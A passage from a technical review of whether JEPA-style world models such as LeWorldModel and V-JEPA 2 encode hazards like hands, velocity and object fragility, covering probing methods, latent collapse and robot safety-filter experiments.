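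The researchers tried ten weights for LeWorldModel's anti-collapse penalty and kept the best for each game. This recovered most of the Pong ball but none of the Golf bars. The improvement in Pong was smaller in the latents a planner would use. After the predictor had run for five steps, the probe's error for the ball was 0.471, compared with 0.163 on real frames.

### Two balls, and two ways to lose one

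*Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (Zhu, Penachio et al., 2026) uses an even simpler scene. A white ball bounces by itself. A red ball moves only when the agent pushes it, and the agent has to bring it to a target without hitting the white one. The researchers trained a small version of LeWorldModel on this scene, with 128 numbers in the latent.

In the first test, which used many pairs of frames, the distance between the two latents had a rank correlation of 0.40 with the distance between the white ball's two positions. For the red ball, the correlation was −0.0008. A planner that minimizes latent distance therefore gets almost no guidance about the red ball, which is the one it is supposed to move.

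Probes in the paper's appendix found little sign that the latent contained the red ball's position, even in a form that would barely affect the total distance. A linear probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.997 with the true position for the white ball, but only 0.16 for the red ball. A small neural network did worse on the red ball, at 0.06.

The same paper also includes two tasks where only the latent distance failed: Reacher, in which a simulated two-joint arm has to reach a target, and Cube, in which a simulated robot arm moves a cube. The correlation between latent distance and physical state was 0.01 in Reacher and 0.02 in Cube. Zhu and colleagues describe these latents as collapsed, but their own results contradict this, since linear probes recovered the positions of Reacher's fingertip and of the cube with correlations above 0.99. A guardrail with a suitable probe could therefore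 use those positions. Planning with the raw distance still succeeded in 85 percent of Reacher trials and 66 percent of Cube trials. The correlation was measured over random pairs of frames, so it is a poor guide to whether the distance shrinks during the last stretch toward a goal.

### Do actions protect what the agent controls?

It is odd that the red ball was the one to go. Levy and colleagues inferred that giving the predictor the agent's actions should favor features the agent affects, and there is an earlier theoretical argument for this. Khetarpal, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *A Unifying Framework for Action-Conditional Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning*, analyzed a linear encoder that predicts its own next latent. In their model, each candidate feature has a number d<sub>a</sub> for each action a, which describes how the feature carries over to the next step when the agent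 takes that action. It is 1 if the feature stays the same, 0 if nothing of it remains and −1 if it flips. Training keeps the features with the highest score, and the score depends on whether the predictor receives the action:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_a[d_a^2]}_{\text{with actions}} = \underbrace{\left(\mathbb{E}_a[d_a]\right)^2}_{\text{without actions}} + \mathrm{Var}_a(d_a)$$

The variance term raises the score of features that behave differently under different actions. If one action leaves a patch unchanged and another flips it, d<sub>a</sub> is 1 for the first action and −1 for the second. The patch's score is then 0 without actions and 1 with them.

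But an unchanging background also scores 1, the maximum, with or without actions. So even in this theory, actions only raise a controllable feature's score to equal the background's. Khetarpal and colleagues also write that their assumptions, including that all actions share the same set of candidate features, are unlikely to hold in practice.

The experiments give the theory little support. LeWorldModel lost the red ball, both Pong bats, the golf ball and the dinosaur, all of which the agent controls, even though its predictor receives the actions. These cases don't refute the theory, because it is about the difference between training with and without actions, and Zhu and colleagues did not train a version without them. Pendharkar did make that comparison, and the controllable patch scored 0.51 both with and without actions.

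The rest of the picture seems to matter more. On PushT, a standard task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block over a plain background, Zhu and colleagues used a linear probe to recover the pusher's position from LeWorldModel with a correlation of 0.97. Karmann and colleagues replaced the background with a wood texture that stayed fixed within each clip. A nonlinear probe's estimates of the pusher's position were then off by 121 units on average, compared with 4 units for a model trained to infer actions. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) reports that if only a small part of the frame responds to actions, an encoder can discard the pusher and the objects and still satisfy the prediction objective. This might apply to a small red ball, though Zhu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

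Training a model to infer the action, instead of giving it the action, preserves information about what the agent controls. In Karmann and colleagues' games, an encoder trained this way captured the bats and the golf ball almost perfectly but lost nearly everything else, including the Pong ball and the Golf bars. For safety, the things it lost matter more. At the dinner table, such an encoder might track the gripper very well but miss the person reaching across.

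### Speed is missing from a single frame

The encoders above lost things that were in the image. Speed is a different case, because a single sharp frame doesn't show it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Frozen in a Frame*, turned this observation into a short proof. Let q be the positions of everything in the scene, g the function that renders them as an image and E the encoder. The latent is then

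$$z = E(g(q))$$

which depends on q alone. Two scenes with the same positions and opposite velocities produce the same image and so the same latent, whatever the encoder's size or training. The failure belongs to the first of the four conditions a feature has to meet, that the sensor can detect it.

Zhang and colleagues then ran linear probes on LeWorldModel's released weights for PushT, Reacher, Cube and TwoRoom, a navigation task. The probes explained 94 to 98 percent of the variance in position but none of the variance in velocity. The proof implies that velocity probes must fail when given a single latent. It doesn't explain why linear probes given two or three consecutive latents also failed, since a change in position reveals speed. A nonlinear probe might have succeeded, but the researchers didn't try one.

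A further test used pairs of simulations that started from the same positions with opposite velocities. In all six settings tested, a predictor that saw only the current latent predicted exactly the same future for both simulations in each pair. A predictor given three past latents could tell the two apart in simple scenes, such as a swinging pendulum. Velocity can therefore be available to the predictor even when no single latent contains it.

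A guardrail that scores V-JEPA 2-AC's single-frame latents one at a time could not distinguish a glass touching down gently from one hitting the table hard if the two frames were equally sharp. The goal cost has the same limitation, because a single goal image does not specify whether to stop at the goal or pass through it at speed. The proof assumes no motion blur, but real cameras blur fast movement, so the latents may retain some information about speed in practice. Giving the guardrail several consecutive latents would, in principle, remove the limitation.

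### What toy scenes say about large encoders

Apart from the released LeWorldModel benchmarks, researchers built nearly all of these scenes to expose the effect. Pendharkar writes that the aim was to show that the failure exists, not how often it occurs, and that the results do not show that V-JEPA or any other pretrained model fails on a real task.

The scenes also lack the redundancy of real ones. Karmann and colleagues sampled the starting positions in their games independently, so that a probe could not predict one object's position from another's. But in a real dining room, a pulled-out chair, a half-eaten meal and a shadow are all evidence that someone is there. An encoder could represent a person poorly and still retain enough of these cues for a probe to detect the person most of the time. A guardrail that relies on them could miss a hand that appears without any of them.

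Each of these models also learned from a single kind of scene, whereas V-JEPA 2 learned from varied internet video that no single scoreboard or tabletop could dominate. V-JEPA 2 therefore seems unlikely to drop a moving ball from its embeddings as completely as LeWorldModel did in Pong. But because its encoder is frozen, reward labels collected later can't restore a missing feature the way they did in Pendharkar's experiment. Pendharkar suggests adding a small reward-trained adapter on top of a frozen encoder, but an adapter can only bring out information that the encoder has kept.

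The velocity proof applies unchanged to a large encoder, provided the encoder receives one sharp frame at a time. In the other experiments, which used small models, the encoder could drop an object that was easy to see and decisive for the task, even when the latent had spare capacity and the loss looked good. None of these signs can therefore count as evidence that V-JEPA 2 encodes a hand or a wine glass, so the encoder has to be tested directly.

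Even when a probe succeeds, the latent may not be usable for planning. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* made its small model's latent usable for planning again by adding a loss for inferring actions. In larger encoders, the same loss restored the probe results but did not improve planning.

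## What does a probe prove, and what can no camera-based probe find?

To find out whether an encoder's latents register a hand or a wine glass, researchers train a probe to read that feature from them. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviewed how the method works in language research and where it misleads, and most of his warnings apply to images too. A test of V-JEPA 2 for human presence would go like this:

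1. Collect video frames and label each one "hand" or "no hand".
2. Run the frames through the frozen encoder and store the latents.
3. Train a small classifier to predict the label from the latent, using only part of the collection. The encoder's weights stay fixed.
4. Score the classifier on the remaining frames.

A probe score well above chance shows that the latents contain information correlated with the label. Belinkov describes two comparisons that help interpret the score. One is a baseline, the same probe trained on the features of an untrained encoder. These random features often contain a surprising amount of information about the label, as they did for the Pong ball. The other is a "skyline", a separate network trained to predict the label directly from the raw input, which estimates the best score possible from that input.

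### Linear, attentive and deeper probes

A linear probe multiplies each number in the latent by a learned weight and adds up the results. V-JEPA 2 produces one vector for each patch of the picture, so researchers usually average the patch vectors and give the probe the average. Averaging works badly for small objects because a glass that covers three of a frame's 256 patches contributes about 1 percent of the average.

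An attentive probe learns how much weight to give each patch. Bardes, Garrido and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video*, used one to evaluate V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2. If x<sub>i</sub> is the vector for patch i, the core of such a probe computes

$$y = \sum_i a_i\, W_V x_i, \qquad a_i = \frac{\exp(q^\top W_K x_i)}{\sum_j \exp(q^\top W_K x_j)}$$

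Training sets the query vector q and the matrices W<sub>V</sub> and W<sub>K</sub>. The weights a<sub>i</sub> add up to one. If q matches the vectors of the three patches that show glass, those patches can receive nearly all the weight, and a classifier then reads the label from y. According to *Video Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures for Facial Expression Recognition* (2026), attentive probing improved V-JEPA's accuracy by 17 points on Kinetics-400, a benchmark of human actions. The training of these encoders does not push features into a form that a linear probe can read. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) similarly notes that linear probes can understate the quality of any encoder trained on local patches rather than on a summary of the whole image.

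Deeper probes add nonlinear layers on top of the averaged vector or after the attention step. For V-JEPA 2, Assran and colleagues used an attentive probe with four layers. When they cut the probe to one layer, average accuracy fell by only 1.0 to 1.4 points.

A study that uses only a linear probe can badly underestimate what an embedding contains. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026) tested frozen encoders on pairs of similar videos, one physically plausible and one not. A pair counted as correct only if the probe classified both videos correctly, so guessing on each video independently would score 25 percent. On the largest V-JEPA 2 encoder, a linear probe on averaged vectors scored 47.9 percent, a deeper probe on the same vectors scored 86.3 percent, and an attentive probe scored 94.4 percent.

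A failed linear probe is therefore poor evidence that a feature is absent. The failure of a strong probe is better evidence, but the probe may still have had too few examples or the wrong design.

### What a successful probe may be reading

If a probe for wine glasses is trained on photographs in which most of the glasses stand in kitchens, it can score well by recognizing kitchens. It would then miss a glass on an office desk and raise a false alarm in a kitchen with no glasses. *Attention, Please!* mentions the same kind of shortcut, in which a classifier identifies a fish by the water around it. It also reports that the parts of an attentive probe that concentrate on the object add the most accuracy. Checking where the weights a<sub>i</sub> fall can therefore expose some shortcuts.

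A stronger safeguard is to photograph the same table with and without the glass and require the right answer for both pictures. The room is the same in both, so recognizing the room doesn't help. To test for fragility, the second picture would have to show something sturdy in the glass's place, ideally of the same shape and size.

A test of fragility should also use types of object that are absent from the probe's training data, such as porcelain vases and cast-iron pans for a probe trained on wine glasses and steel cups. If a researcher instead splits a collection of photographs at random, the same wine glasses appear in both training and testing, and the probe can pass by learning what a wine glass looks like.

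When paired pictures are not available, a researcher can shuffle labels within groups. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used this check on language models, where a state's position in a chain of reasoning was the misleading cue. For the glasses, the researcher would shuffle the "glass" and "no glass" labels among the kitchen photographs, then among the office photographs separately, and train a second probe on the shuffled labels. This probe can still learn that kitchens have more glasses, but not which kitchen photographs show one. How much better the original probe performs is a measure of what the latents reveal beyond the type of room.

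A large probe can also succeed by memorizing. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. As a control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which a probe could learn only by memorizing. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

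| Probe on ELMo | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the nonlinear one could have learned almost any labeling, so its success is weaker evidence about ELMo. Probes flexible enough to find a nonlinear feature in a video encoder are also the most prone to memorizing. Hewitt and Liang reduced this problem by shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, which raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy.

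Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of single words and that it is less clear how to extend them to other properties. A control task gives a word the same random label each time it appears, but a photograph usually appears only once. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) adds that the latents may help a probe solve the random task, so a high control score may not be due to the probe alone.

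For video, Punzo and colleagues shuffled the labels within each pair and retrained the attentive probe. Its score on V-JEPA 2 fell from 94.0 percent to 8.8 percent in a single run, and its accuracy on individual videos fell to about half, so the probe's flexibility alone does not explain its success. The original probe's score dropped by 30 points when they tested it on videos with scrambled frame order and by 73 points on videos that repeated a single frame, so it was not relying on static appearance.

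### A readable feature may not affect the cost

Even a well-controlled probe shows only that a feature can be read from the embedding, not that the model uses it. Belinkov counts this as a main limitation of probing, because the probe and the original model are trained separately. In a planner, the corresponding question is whether the feature changes the cost.

In *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared four versions of LeWorldModel that differed only in their extra training losses, using the block-pushing task PushT. Scores of linear probes for the state of the scene and the robot's actions differed by at most 0.03 across the four versions, on a scale where 1 is perfect, but success rates ranged from 49 to 93 percent. For each starting position, Wang and colleagues also ranked 64 random plans by the goal cost and by how close each plan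 really came to the goal. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.28 for the weakest version and about 0.41 for the best.

In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, Singh (2026) found an even wider gap in a small reproduction of LeWorldModel, which had to move an agent between two rooms. A linear probe recovered the agent's position almost perfectly. The planner minimized the distance between latents, but that distance stopped growing once the agent was about 80 units from the goal. Beyond 120 units it shrank slightly, so moving away from the goal could lower the cost.

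Singh then kept the model unchanged and replaced the goal cost with the distance between the positions the probe read out. For goals 100 steps away, the success rate rose from 26 to 88 percent. With a small network trained to estimate how many steps separate two frames, it reached 98 percent.

A guardrail built on a probe would have to read predicted latents, and Singh's results show how a readout can fail on them. On the weights released by LeWorldModel's developers, which had a less accurate predictor, the step-counting network was off by 10 frames on real latents and 18 on predicted ones. Training the network on both kinds of latents nearly closed this gap, but the planner still reached only 34 percent of the goals with it, compared with 70 percent with the less flexible linear position probe. Singh tested one simple environment with one training run per model, so the numbers may not carry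 over to other settings.

### Rare hazards and high accuracy

If a hand appears in one frame in a hundred, a probe that always answers "no hand" is 99 percent accurate. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by giving both kinds of frame equal weight:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{share of hazardous frames detected} + \text{share of safe frames cleared}\right)$$

The probe that always predicts "no hand" misses every hand and labels every other frame correctly, so it scores 50 percent, the same as a coin flip.

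Balanced accuracy doesn't show how many alarms are false. Suppose a hand appears in one frame in a thousand, and a probe detects 95 percent of the hands and clears 95 percent of the other frames, for a balanced accuracy of 95 percent. In 100,000 frames, it detects 95 of the 100 hands but also raises 4,995 false alarms, so about 98 percent of its alarms are wrong. A planner that acted on them would keep rejecting harmless plans, and a developer might respond by lowering the guardrail's weight.

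### Measuring the missing information

We can learn little about safety from a probe's score until we compare it with what a robot does. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) measured both in *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*. They built safety filters, which check a robot's proposed action and switch to a fallback when they predict a failure. The filters worked entirely on latents, and they identified two ways missing information can undermine such filters. In an estimation gap, the latent doesn't determine whether the present situation is safe. In a prediction gap, a failure is detectable from the latent once it has happened, but the model can't use the latent to forecast it.

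To detect an estimation gap, they estimated the mutual information between an observation X and its safety label Y, which is either "safe" or "unsafe". Let P be the true probability of each label given the observation, and Q the probability that a probe assigns. Then

$$H(Y \mid X) = H(P,Q) - D(P \,\|\, Q) \;\leq\; H(P,Q), \qquad \text{so} \qquad I(X;Y) \;\geq\; H(Y) - H(P,Q)$$

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the observation, H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains afterward, and the mutual information is the difference between them. H(P,Q) is the probe's cross-entropy, which is high when the probe gives the correct label a low probability. D(P‖Q) is the part of the cross-entropy that comes from the probe's errors. It is never negative, so using the cross-entropy in place of H(Y | X) gives a lower bound on the mutual information. Kim and colleagues divided this bound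 by H(Y), so 1 means that the observation determines the label and 0 means that the probe found no information about it.

Suppose 10 percent of frames are unsafe, so that H(Y) is 0.47 bits. A probe that gives every frame a 10 percent chance of being unsafe also has a cross-entropy of 0.47 bits, so its information score is zero. If it labels every frame safe, its accuracy is 90 percent.

The bound guarantees that the information is there when the score is high, but a low score may just reflect a weak probe. Kim and colleagues used a linear probe on the frozen image encoder of each world model and adjusted the probe's probabilities on separate data so that overconfidence would not lower the score.

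### The wax experiment

A robot with a color camera and an infrared camera held a pan of wax over a hot plate, and the filter had to lift the pan before the wax overheated. Kim and colleagues recorded 180 remote-controlled runs and labeled a frame unsafe when the wax's average brightness in the infrared image passed 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the color image, wax close to overheating can look much like cooler wax, although melting is sometimes visible.

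The world model was a version of Dreamer, not a JEPA. Dreamer learns by reconstructing its observations, and its latent carries information forward from earlier frames. The researchers also trained a failure classifier ℓ on the latents, with negative values for unsafe states, and let this training adjust the encoder. From ℓ they computed the value of each latent state z:

$$V(z) = \min\left\{\ell(z),\; \max_a V(f(z,a))\right\}$$

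Here f is the world model's prediction for action a, and the formula omits a discount factor and an average over possible outcomes. V(z) is the worst safety margin the robot will meet from then on if it takes the best available escape. When V for the next predicted state fell to 0.3 or below, the filter took over and carried out the escape.

With the color camera alone, the probe's accuracy was 0.87, but its balanced accuracy was only 0.63 and its normalized information 0.22. Balanced accuracy averages the shares of safe and unsafe frames classified correctly, so if the probe cleared every safe frame, it detected only about a quarter of the unsafe ones. With the infrared camera alone, accuracy was 0.97 and normalized information 0.80. The sample was small, with only 40 recordings for the probes, four of which were used for the final test.

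The robot's behavior matched the low information score. In 17 of 20 trials, the camera-only filter failed to lift the pan. A simulation by the same researchers suggests why. A small vehicle starts on a hot disk, and its camera image shows burns only after it has left the disk. The camera-only filter kept the vehicle on the disk because, in its world model, leaving led to a visible failure. A filter that also received infrared images drove the vehicle off before it overheated.

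Kim and colleagues trained a third world model for the wax task. It received only color images but had to reconstruct the infrared ones as well, so the robot needed no infrared camera after training.

| Input to the world model | Images it reconstructed | Normalized information | Trials with a lift | Infrared brightness at intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color | Color | 0.22 | 3 of 20 | 0.59 ± 0.30 |
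| Color and infrared | Color and infrared | 0.85 | 20 of 20 | 0.70 ± 0.07 |
| Color | Color and infrared | 0.15 | 20 of 20 | 0.52 ± 0.21 |

The third model lifted the pan every time, even though its information score was no better than the first model's, so a low score did not reliably predict failure. Kim and colleagues explain that the filter learned how to intervene but not when. It acted at widely varying temperatures and usually too early, whereas the filter with infrared input waited until the wax was close to the limit. They could not determine whether the infrared training had improved the latents or the predictions. The probe also read the encoder's output for the current image, while the filter used Dreamer's full latent, which might reflect how long the pan had been on the heat.

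The task was also easy. The arm could move only up and down, and lifting the pan was always safe, so a filter that lifted it far too early would still have scored 20 out of 20. At a dinner table, the right response to a hazard depends on where the hand or the glass is.

### The rice experiment

The second task used an opaque bottle that was either full of rice or empty. A separately trained controller tilted the bottle, and the filter had to stop the controller if rice would spill. The color camera clearly shows a spill once grains are on the table, but it does not show whether the bottle contains rice. Touch sensors on the gripper provide some evidence of that.

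This world model resembles V-JEPA 2-AC more closely than Dreamer does. It used DINOv3-S, a small pretrained image encoder, to encode each image, and a trained predictor to forecast the encoder's future latents from the robot's actions. The controller proposed an action chunk, a sequence of 16 time steps of movement. The world model predicted the result, and a classifier estimated the probability of a spill in each predicted frame. If every probability was below a threshold, the robot carried out the first half of the chunk and planned again. Otherwise it held still.

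The camera-only model could represent spills, but for many of the action chunks that caused one, it predicted a lower probability of a spill than a second model that also received touch data. This difference barely showed in their average performance. Across the recorded sequences, the camera-only model had an F1 score of 0.988, and the model with touch had 0.991. F1 combines the share of safe sequences a model recognizes with how often it is right when it predicts safety.

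Kim and colleagues left the world model unchanged and adjusted the threshold using conformal calibration. They collected 50 spills, looked up the probability the model gave each one, and set the threshold so that about 12 percent of the spills fell below it. If future spills resemble the collected ones, the filter will let through about 12 percent of them. The threshold was 0.24 for the model with touch and 0.02 for the camera-only model, so with the camera-only model the robot stopped whenever the predicted chance of a spill reached 2 percent.

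They then ran each filter 50 times with a full bottle and 50 times with an empty one. With the full bottle, each filter let the robot spill rice in 7 trials, close to the target. With the empty bottle, where tilting was harmless, the filter with touch allowed the movement in 30 trials and the camera-only filter in 9. Calibration made the camera-only filter about as safe as the one with touch, but also made it block 82 percent of the harmless movements. It did not help the model tell a full bottle from an empty one.

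### What the camera missed and what the encoder dropped

A low probe score can mean that the sensor never recorded the feature or that the encoder discarded it. Belinkov's skyline, a network trained directly on the raw images, helps to tell which. If the skyline can identify the hazard and no probe on the latents can, the encoder has probably lost the information or stored it in a form the probes can't read. If the skyline fails too, the images probably lack the information, and a second sensor can confirm this.

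The encoder clearly dropped Pendharkar's corner patch, since pixel reconstruction kept it. The rice bottle is clearly a sensor limit, because a full bottle and an empty one can look identical from outside until the bottle tips. The wax example is closer to a sensor limit than to an encoder failure. Kim and colleagues trained the encoder on the failure labels, which would have rewarded it for keeping any visible sign of overheating, and the probe still found little.

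No probe on a camera's latents can separate two situations that produce the same images. A probe therefore can't detect the temperature of a pan that looks the same hot or cold, or the contents of a closed box. The limit applies to a glass and a plastic copy of it only if they look the same to the camera. Video can reveal some of these differences, since steam may rise from the pan, or the box may sag when someone lifts it. A probe may also predict correctly from context, because most pans on a lit stove are hot, but those predictions will be wrong for the exceptions.

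The processing between the camera and the encoder can also remove a feature. V-JEPA 2-AC's encoder receives frames of 256 by 256 pixels, so a hairline crack in a glass could be visible in the camera's original picture but vanish when the software shrinks the picture. A test for sensor limits should train one network on the original pictures and another on the reduced frames.

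## Do the embeddings tell a fragile object from a sturdy one?

No one appears to have published a test of whether a JEPA encoder's latents represent fragility. The closest evidence comes from a vision-language model used to pick the more fragile of two objects, from probes for material and shape in image encoders, and from probes for mass, friction and bounciness in V-JEPA 2.

### What a camera can show

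An object breaks when the load on it exceeds what it can bear, and that limit depends mostly on its material and shape. Porcelain cracks where steel bends, and a thin stem snaps before a thick base. A camera usually captures the shape, often gives good evidence of the material, and may show a crack or the thickness of a rim. It does not show whether a closed cardboard box holds eggs or socks, nor does it capture a flaw inside a ceramic handle or the microscopic scratches that largely determine how strong a particular piece of glass is.

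The load on an object is just as hard to see. When a gripper closes on a rigid glass, its fingers stop at about the same width whether they press lightly or hard. V-JEPA 2-AC's predictor receives the gripper's pose and the planned change in that pose, but no force data, so it has little information to distinguish a light grip from a hard one until the glass breaks.

Fragility shows only when something breaks, and most glasses in internet video presumably don't break on camera. The encoder may still learn what glass looks like for other reasons, for instance because one half of a wine glass helps to predict the latent of the other half. A fragility probe would have to rely on visual signs like these.

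### A direct test, on a vision-language model

Gao, Sarkar and colleagues (2023), in *Physically Grounded Vision-Language Models for Robotic Manipulation*, collected human judgments of fragility in a dataset called PhysObjects. Crowd workers looked at photographs of two household objects and chose the more fragile one, meaning the one they would handle more carefully to avoid breaking it. The researchers then used these choices to train InstructBLIP, a model that answers written questions about images. They asked it "Is this object fragile?" about each object o and turned the answers into a comparison:

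$$s(o) = \frac{p(\text{yes} \mid o)}{p(\text{no} \mid o)}, \qquad P(o_1 \text{ more fragile than } o_2) = \frac{s(o_1)}{s(o_1) + s(o_2)}$$

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and "no" a probability of 0.2 for a wine glass, the glass scores 0.8/0.2 = 4. A mug with equal probabilities scores 1, so the model estimates a probability of 4/(4 + 1) = 4/5 that people would pick the glass. Training raised this estimate for whichever object people had picked. The table gives percent accuracy on objects the model had not seen in training. The first row is for a language model that received only each object's category name, such as "mug", and some solved examples.

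| Model | Fragility | Material | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, category names only | 64.9 | 73.9 | 82.2 |
| InstructBLIP before training | 78.4 | 67.1 | 85.8 |
| InstructBLIP after training | 94.6 | 84.6 | 90.1 |

Training changed only the Q-Former, the component that passes image features to the language model, and left the image encoder frozen. The Q-Former therefore worked much like a large probe, and the improvement suggests that the encoder's features already contained most of the information people use to judge fragility. But that encoder had learned from images paired with captions, which often name materials, whereas V-JEPA 2's encoder learned without any text.

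The fragility test was small. The published percentages fit a test of 37 pairs, of which the model got 29 right before training and 35 after. When the researchers reworded the question as "Is this object easily breakable?", the trained model's accuracy fell to 83.8 percent, or 31 pairs.

The labels are a bigger problem because they are crowd workers' judgments, and nobody tested whether the objects broke easily. All three workers agreed on only 53 percent of the fragility examples. A plastic cup that looked like glass would have been labeled fragile, and a model that made the same mistake would have been scored as correct. Gao and colleagues also put objects from the same categories in both the training and test sets wherever they could, so a high score doesn't show that the model can judge unfamiliar kinds of objects.

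### Material and shape in image encoders

Without a fragility test for encoders trained only on images or video, the best substitute is to test for properties that contribute to fragility. In *Seeing What Tastes Good*, Oneata, Elliott and Frank (2025) trained linear probes to predict 278 attributes, such as "made of wood" and "is dangerous", for 1,854 kinds of objects. They averaged the embeddings of several photographs of each kind and tested the probes on kinds left out of the probes' training. Their score is a probe's F1 minus the F1 expected from guessing.

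None of the encoders was a JEPA. The most similar was DINOv2, which also learns by matching latents instead of pixels, and it averaged 44.5 across all attributes. ViT-MAE, which reconstructs pixels, averaged 35.6, and an untrained encoder averaged 15.4. SigLIP, which learned from images with captions, had the highest average of the image encoders at 50.1, so text helped, though DINOv2 scored fairly close to it without text.

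Results for single attributes were uneven. For example, Swin-V2, an image encoder that the researchers describe as trained without labels, scored 78.5 for "has 4 legs", 46.1 for "made of wood" and 38.7 for "is dangerous". A language model that never received an image scored 51.0 for "is dangerous".

The mistakes suggest how a fragility probe might go wrong. The probes on image encoders classified a tablecloth as having four legs, probably because tablecloths appear on tables. Oneata and colleagues found that attributes were easier to predict when they coincided with one broad category, such as food. For DINOv2, the correlation between how predictable an attribute was and how closely it matched a single category was 0.55. A fragility probe could score well in a kitchen by recognizing tableware, but it would then classify the steel cups as fragile too. The study also labeled kinds of objects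 rather than individual ones. "Cup" had one label for each attribute, so the results do not show whether an encoder can distinguish a glass cup from a plastic one.

Shape is easier to recover. According to *DINOv3* (2025), a linear predictor on the model's frozen features recovers object outlines and relative depth. *Probing and Bridging Geometry-Interaction Cues for Affordance Reasoning in Vision Foundation Models* (2026) used linear probes to locate affordances, the uses that an object's parts offer, such as cutting or holding. Image models whose features captured geometry better also did better on affordances. Affordances are dispositions, as fragility is, so these probes show that some dispositions can be read from shape. You can tell from a knife's edge that it cuts, but shape alone won't always separate fragile objects from sturdy ones, because a wine glass and an acrylic copy can have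 exactly the same geometry.

### Properties that appear only in motion

Video encoders could have an advantage here, because an object's movement often reveals what its appearance does not. Zhan, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring Dynamic Physical Properties from Video Foundation Models*, tested this for three properties: the elasticity of a bouncing ball, the viscosity of a poured liquid, and the friction between a sliding object and a surface. Elasticity, for example, is the ratio of the ball's speed just after the bounce to its speed just before. It can be calculated from the height of the drop and the height of the rebound:

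$$e = \frac{v_{\text{after}}}{v_{\text{before}}} = \sqrt{\frac{h_{\text{bounce}}}{h_{\text{drop}}}}$$

The researchers compared V-JEPA 2 with DynamiCrafter, a model trained to generate video. They froze both and trained an attentive probe for each property on 10,000 simulated clips. They tested the probes on simulated clips of the same kind, on simulated clips with different lighting, colors and camera angles, and on 100 real videos. As a reference, they measured the relevant cue directly, for instance by tracking the ball's height. The table gives the correlation between estimated and true values.

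| Property | Method | Same simulation | Changed simulation | Real video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity | V-JEPA 2 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| | DynamiCrafter | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| | Direct measurement | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Viscosity | V-JEPA 2 | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| | DynamiCrafter | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| | Direct measurement | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Friction | V-JEPA 2 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
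| | DynamiCrafter | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.25 |
| | Direct measurement | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.83 |

Both encoders contain information about all three properties, and neither is consistently better. The drop on real video seems to come more from the probes than from the encoders. When Zhan and colleagues trained the friction probes further on real clips whose objects and surfaces differed from those in the test, the correlation rose to 0.73 for V-JEPA 2 and 0.80 for DynamiCrafter. A developer who trained a guardrail's probe in simulation and never checked it on real footage could therefore end up with a poor guardrail even though the encoder is adequate.

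Comparing two videos was easier than estimating a value. On real clips, V-JEPA 2's probes ranked pairs by elasticity and by viscosity with an AUC of 0.99 for each (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). For friction, the AUC was 0.48 before the extra training and 0.87 after it.

In each of these clips, the event that reveals the property has already happened. The ball has bounced, or the brick has slid to a stop. For fragility, that event is the break itself, which a guardrail is supposed to prevent.

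Mass is more promising, because an object can reveal its mass without being damaged. *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* (Kaszyński, 2026) uses Physics 101, a collection of laboratory videos of 101 objects made of materials such as foam, metal, wood and porcelain. Probes predicted which of two unfamiliar objects was heavier. One probe received V-JEPA 2's latents for 16 frames of video, another received DINOv2's embedding of a single frame, and a third received only the objects' volumes. The table gives each probe's AUC.

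| What the object does | V-JEPA 2, video | DINOv2, one frame | Volume only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hangs on a spring | 0.905 | 0.819 | 0.761 |
| Falls | 0.657 | 0.718 | 0.531 |
| Slides down a ramp | 0.727 | 0.817 | 0.733 |

V-JEPA 2 did best with the spring, which a heavier object stretches further. On the ramp, mass cancels out of the object's acceleration, so the probe can't infer mass from movement and has to go by appearance, as a guardrail would before the robot touches anything. There V-JEPA 2 did worse than a single-frame image encoder and no better than a prediction from volume alone. Part of this deficit may come from averaging V-JEPA 2's patch vectors, which Kaszyński did in the paper's simulated tests and probably here too.

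The same contrast is sharper in the paper's simulated collisions. Two identical-looking balls collided, and probes had to compare collisions by the balls' mass ratio and bounciness. Accuracy was 88.0 percent with V-JEPA 2 and 77.3 percent with a DINOv2 encoder of the same size. Training on video therefore helps with properties that show only in movement, and a larger image encoder is not a substitute for it.

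Kaszyński also reports that a classifier identified an object's material with only 15.4 percent accuracy, where chance was 11 percent. But the classifier's input was a short coded message that other networks had learned to extract from V-JEPA 2's latents to compare masses. The result is therefore weak evidence about how much information on material V-JEPA 2's own latents contain.

### Does V-JEPA 2 have a general grasp of physics?

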